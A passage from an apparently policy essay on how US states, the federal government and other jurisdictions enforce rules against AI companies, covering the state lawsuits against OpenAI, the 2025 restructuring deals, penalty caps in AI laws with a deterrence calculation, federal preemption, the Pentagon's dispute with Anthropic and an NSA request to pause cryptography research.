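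The cases against OpenAI have less support so far than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which involved 42 attorneys general. Nine states sued OpenAI before California did, although 42 states are investigating it. Eight of the nine have Republican attorneys general and California's is a Democrat, which makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the cases as partisan.

### The restructuring agreements of 2025

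A year before it sued, California had made a deal with OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit and planned to restructure so that its business arm could raise money by selling ordinary shares. Under its first plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it was based.

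Delaware and California let OpenAI go ahead with a revised recapitalization plan in October 2025. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" after a review of more than a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received a stake of about 26%, worth about $130 billion.

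Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists the commitments Delaware obtained. Only the Foundation may appoint and remove the business's directors. The business must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, share its research and intellectual property with the Foundation, and notify the attorney general before any major change in governance. These terms give the states information about the company and legal power over it that they do not have with most firms.

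Critics doubted that the terms would restrain a company under pressure to make a profit. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported unanswered questions about what would keep the Foundation independent. California requires most directors of the business to be independent, but *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that the board itself decides who meets this standard. A director with a conflict of interest could still count as independent by persuading the other directors that the conflict was harmless.

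The agreements are poor evidence about discipline, because the states were not punishing an offence, but they do show something about bargaining power. OpenAI had denied a report that it might leave California, yet Bonta listed the company's promise to stay among the concessions he had secured, according to Fortune. A state that accepts such a promise partly in return for approval shows that it values the firm's presence, which gives the firm something to trade. The promise also makes it harder for OpenAI to threaten to leave. California has since sued both the Foundation and the business, so the deal did not protect them from a later case.

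### Maximum penalties in AI laws

The lawsuits rest mainly on general laws because the new AI laws are recent and, outside Europe, their penalties are small. The table compares the maximum penalties with yearly revenue of $40 billion, four times OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Share of $40 billion | Time needed to earn it |
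|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.0025% to 0.0075% | 13 to 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | 11 days |
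| EU AI Act, banned uses | Fines possible since August 2025 | 7% of worldwide revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | 7% | 26 days |
| Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.00005% | 15 seconds |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow their published plans and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company just above that line, the $1 million limit on fines is 0.2% of revenue, 80 times the share for OpenAI. Like the German cap on fines in the Volkswagen case, the limit favours the largest firms because it is the same for every firm.

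The American penalties are smaller than those first proposed. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that included cutting them to $1 million and $3 million.

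The European figures need adjusting for growth because the law bases the maximum fine on a company's revenue in the previous financial year. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so a 3% fine would be about $390 million, or 1% of its current annualized revenue. If a firm's revenue triples every year, its maximum fine is only a third of the intended share of its current revenue. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI and leave the 3% limit in place.

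### A test of the deterrence condition

SB 53 is a simple case for checking whether the expected sanction exceeds the gain from breaking the law. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue has a new model that will add 10%, or about $77 million a week, and keeps half of that after the cost of running the model. An honest safety report would take another week of testing. If the developer instead publishes a report that misdescribes the tests, it gains about $38 million by releasing the model a week earlier.

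A $1 million penalty would leave the developer $37 million ahead even if the state were certain to catch it. Total penalties would exceed the gain only if a court found at least 39 separate violations in the same report. Under the European limit, a $390 million fine would deter the developer if the chance of punishment were above about 10%.

The penalty limit in SB 53 works better when a developer has less to gain from a violation. If writing a report costs $200,000 and delays nothing, a $1 million penalty deters a developer that expects more than a 20% chance of punishment. SB 53 can therefore discourage carelessness, but the penalty alone does little to deter a company that stands to gain millions from a deliberate breach.

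SB 53's disclosure duties could still support enforcement under other laws. Once a developer publishes a safety plan, an attorney general can compare its conduct with its promises and sue under a consumer protection law, where the number of violations may be much higher. Employees, investors and customers can make the same comparison. SB 53 may therefore deter developers more through the evidence it produces than through its fines.

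Low maximum fines in home states and high ones in Europe are what we would expect if governments protect firms that matter to their own economies, but general legal tradition accounts for part of the difference. European privacy and competition laws also set fines as a share of revenue, whereas American states usually set a sum for each violation. Korea fits neither pattern. The maximum fine in its AI law is 30 million won, about a 20,000th of the privacy fine on Coupang, so Korea can write laws that threaten large technology companies and chose not to here. Its government wants to build up a domestic AI industry, which fits the explanation that governments protect national champions.

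### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep those laws. The order can't cancel a state law, which only Congress or a court can do, but a state whose law carries a $1 million penalty might give up the law to keep the money.

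The lawsuits against OpenAI are less exposed because Florida, the eight other states and California all rely on consumer protection or nuisance laws that apply to any company. A challenge aimed at AI laws would not obviously reach them, but a broadly worded act of Congress could. Much depends on the wording of any such act, and on whether the Republican attorneys general suing OpenAI would accept a bill from their own party that ended their cases.

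Congress has not agreed on a national AI law to replace the state ones. A comprehensive bill is still pending, although OpenAI and Anthropic both support it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Industry support can suggest that a bill is sensible, or that it is milder than the rules companies would otherwise face.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have allowed the government to block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required model evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the passage on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the passage.

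The requirement that harm be imminent could keep officials from acting in time. Suppose they believe that a model has a 5% chance of causing $500 billion of damage within two years. The expected loss of $25 billion is enough to justify a long delay, but the disaster is neither probable nor imminent, so a judge who applied the standard strictly would have to let the company release the model. By the time the danger became imminent, copies might be running in thousands of places. A law could avoid this problem by making the developer prove that a model is safe enough, as drug makers do, but officials could then block useful products simply by refusing to be convinced.

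A court test also has a legitimate purpose, as Anthropic's experience illustrates. A government that can block a product without going to court can use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to apply the supply-chain label, as the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later did, and to invoke the Defense Production Act. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to fill government orders. Anthropic pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

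The label threatened far more than Anthropic's contract with the department. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Google and Amazon sell to the military, and Anthropic runs Claude on their computers. Full enforcement could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions might cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

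The courts gave Anthropic only partial protection. A California ruling blocked the measures in March, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. By late September, Anthropic's head was standing beside the president at the White House, so the rift did not stop the two sides from working together.

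The department had an ordinary right to stop buying Claude. A military that can't accept a supplier's terms should look for another, and OpenAI was ready to take the work. The department went further with the label by trying to make other customers leave too. Like China's halt to Ant Group's share sale, the label hurt a company without any finding that the company had broken the law.

### The request to pause cryptography research

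In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

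In a joint statement on 5 December, the firms said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The NSA thus got some of what it wanted without publicly threatening punishment.

The request shows the limits of what the government can ask for. It does not show that the government is too weak to discipline the firms, because they had not broken a law. An agency that protects military secrets has good reason to fear a sudden break in common encryption. As a codebreaker, it may also prefer to be among the few who know about a weakness. Neither a company nor the public can easily tell which motive lies behind a private request. A published rule on how to disclose such findings would reduce that doubt.

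### Weakness, or strength used for other ends

The states' suits against OpenAI suggest that states are not generally weak enforcers, but they are a limited test of how a firm's size affects enforcement. OpenAI is still small relative to California, so Bonta could sue without endangering jobs or the state budget. His suit doesn't show what California would do if OpenAI became as important to it as Samsung is to Korea.

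The AI laws give a better reason to suspect weakness. Legislators in California and New York first proposed or passed penalties large enough to worry a developer, then settled for sums that a developer earns in minutes. They may have retreated because of industry lobbying, fear of losing investment, or sympathy with the industry's aims. They may also have been unwilling to impose ruinous fines for breaking safety rules when they didn't yet know which rules made sense. The text of the laws would look the same in each case.

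Federal officials, by contrast, threatened Anthropic's whole business within weeks of a disagreement over contract terms, so any dependence on AI firms did not stop them from acting against one. They did this even though their administration defends American technology companies against foreign regulators and is trying to free them from state laws.

These choices give AI companies the wrong incentives. A California developer that misdescribes a safety test could face a $1 million penalty under SB 53, while one that refuses the federal government's terms for military use of its models may lose billions in sales. A company that cared only about money would put far more effort into pleasing federal officials than into accurate safety reports. The financial difference would shrink if courts keep blocking retaliation, or if judges in the state lawsuits find a large number of violations.

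Federal power would look more like discipline if officials used it against a company that had broken a safety rule and was on good terms with the White House. The July incident gave them a chance to do so, since it crossed state lines and involved OpenAI, which had just taken over military work from Anthropic. California brought the case instead, and a state judge in San Francisco will decide whether OpenAI has to change how it tests its models.
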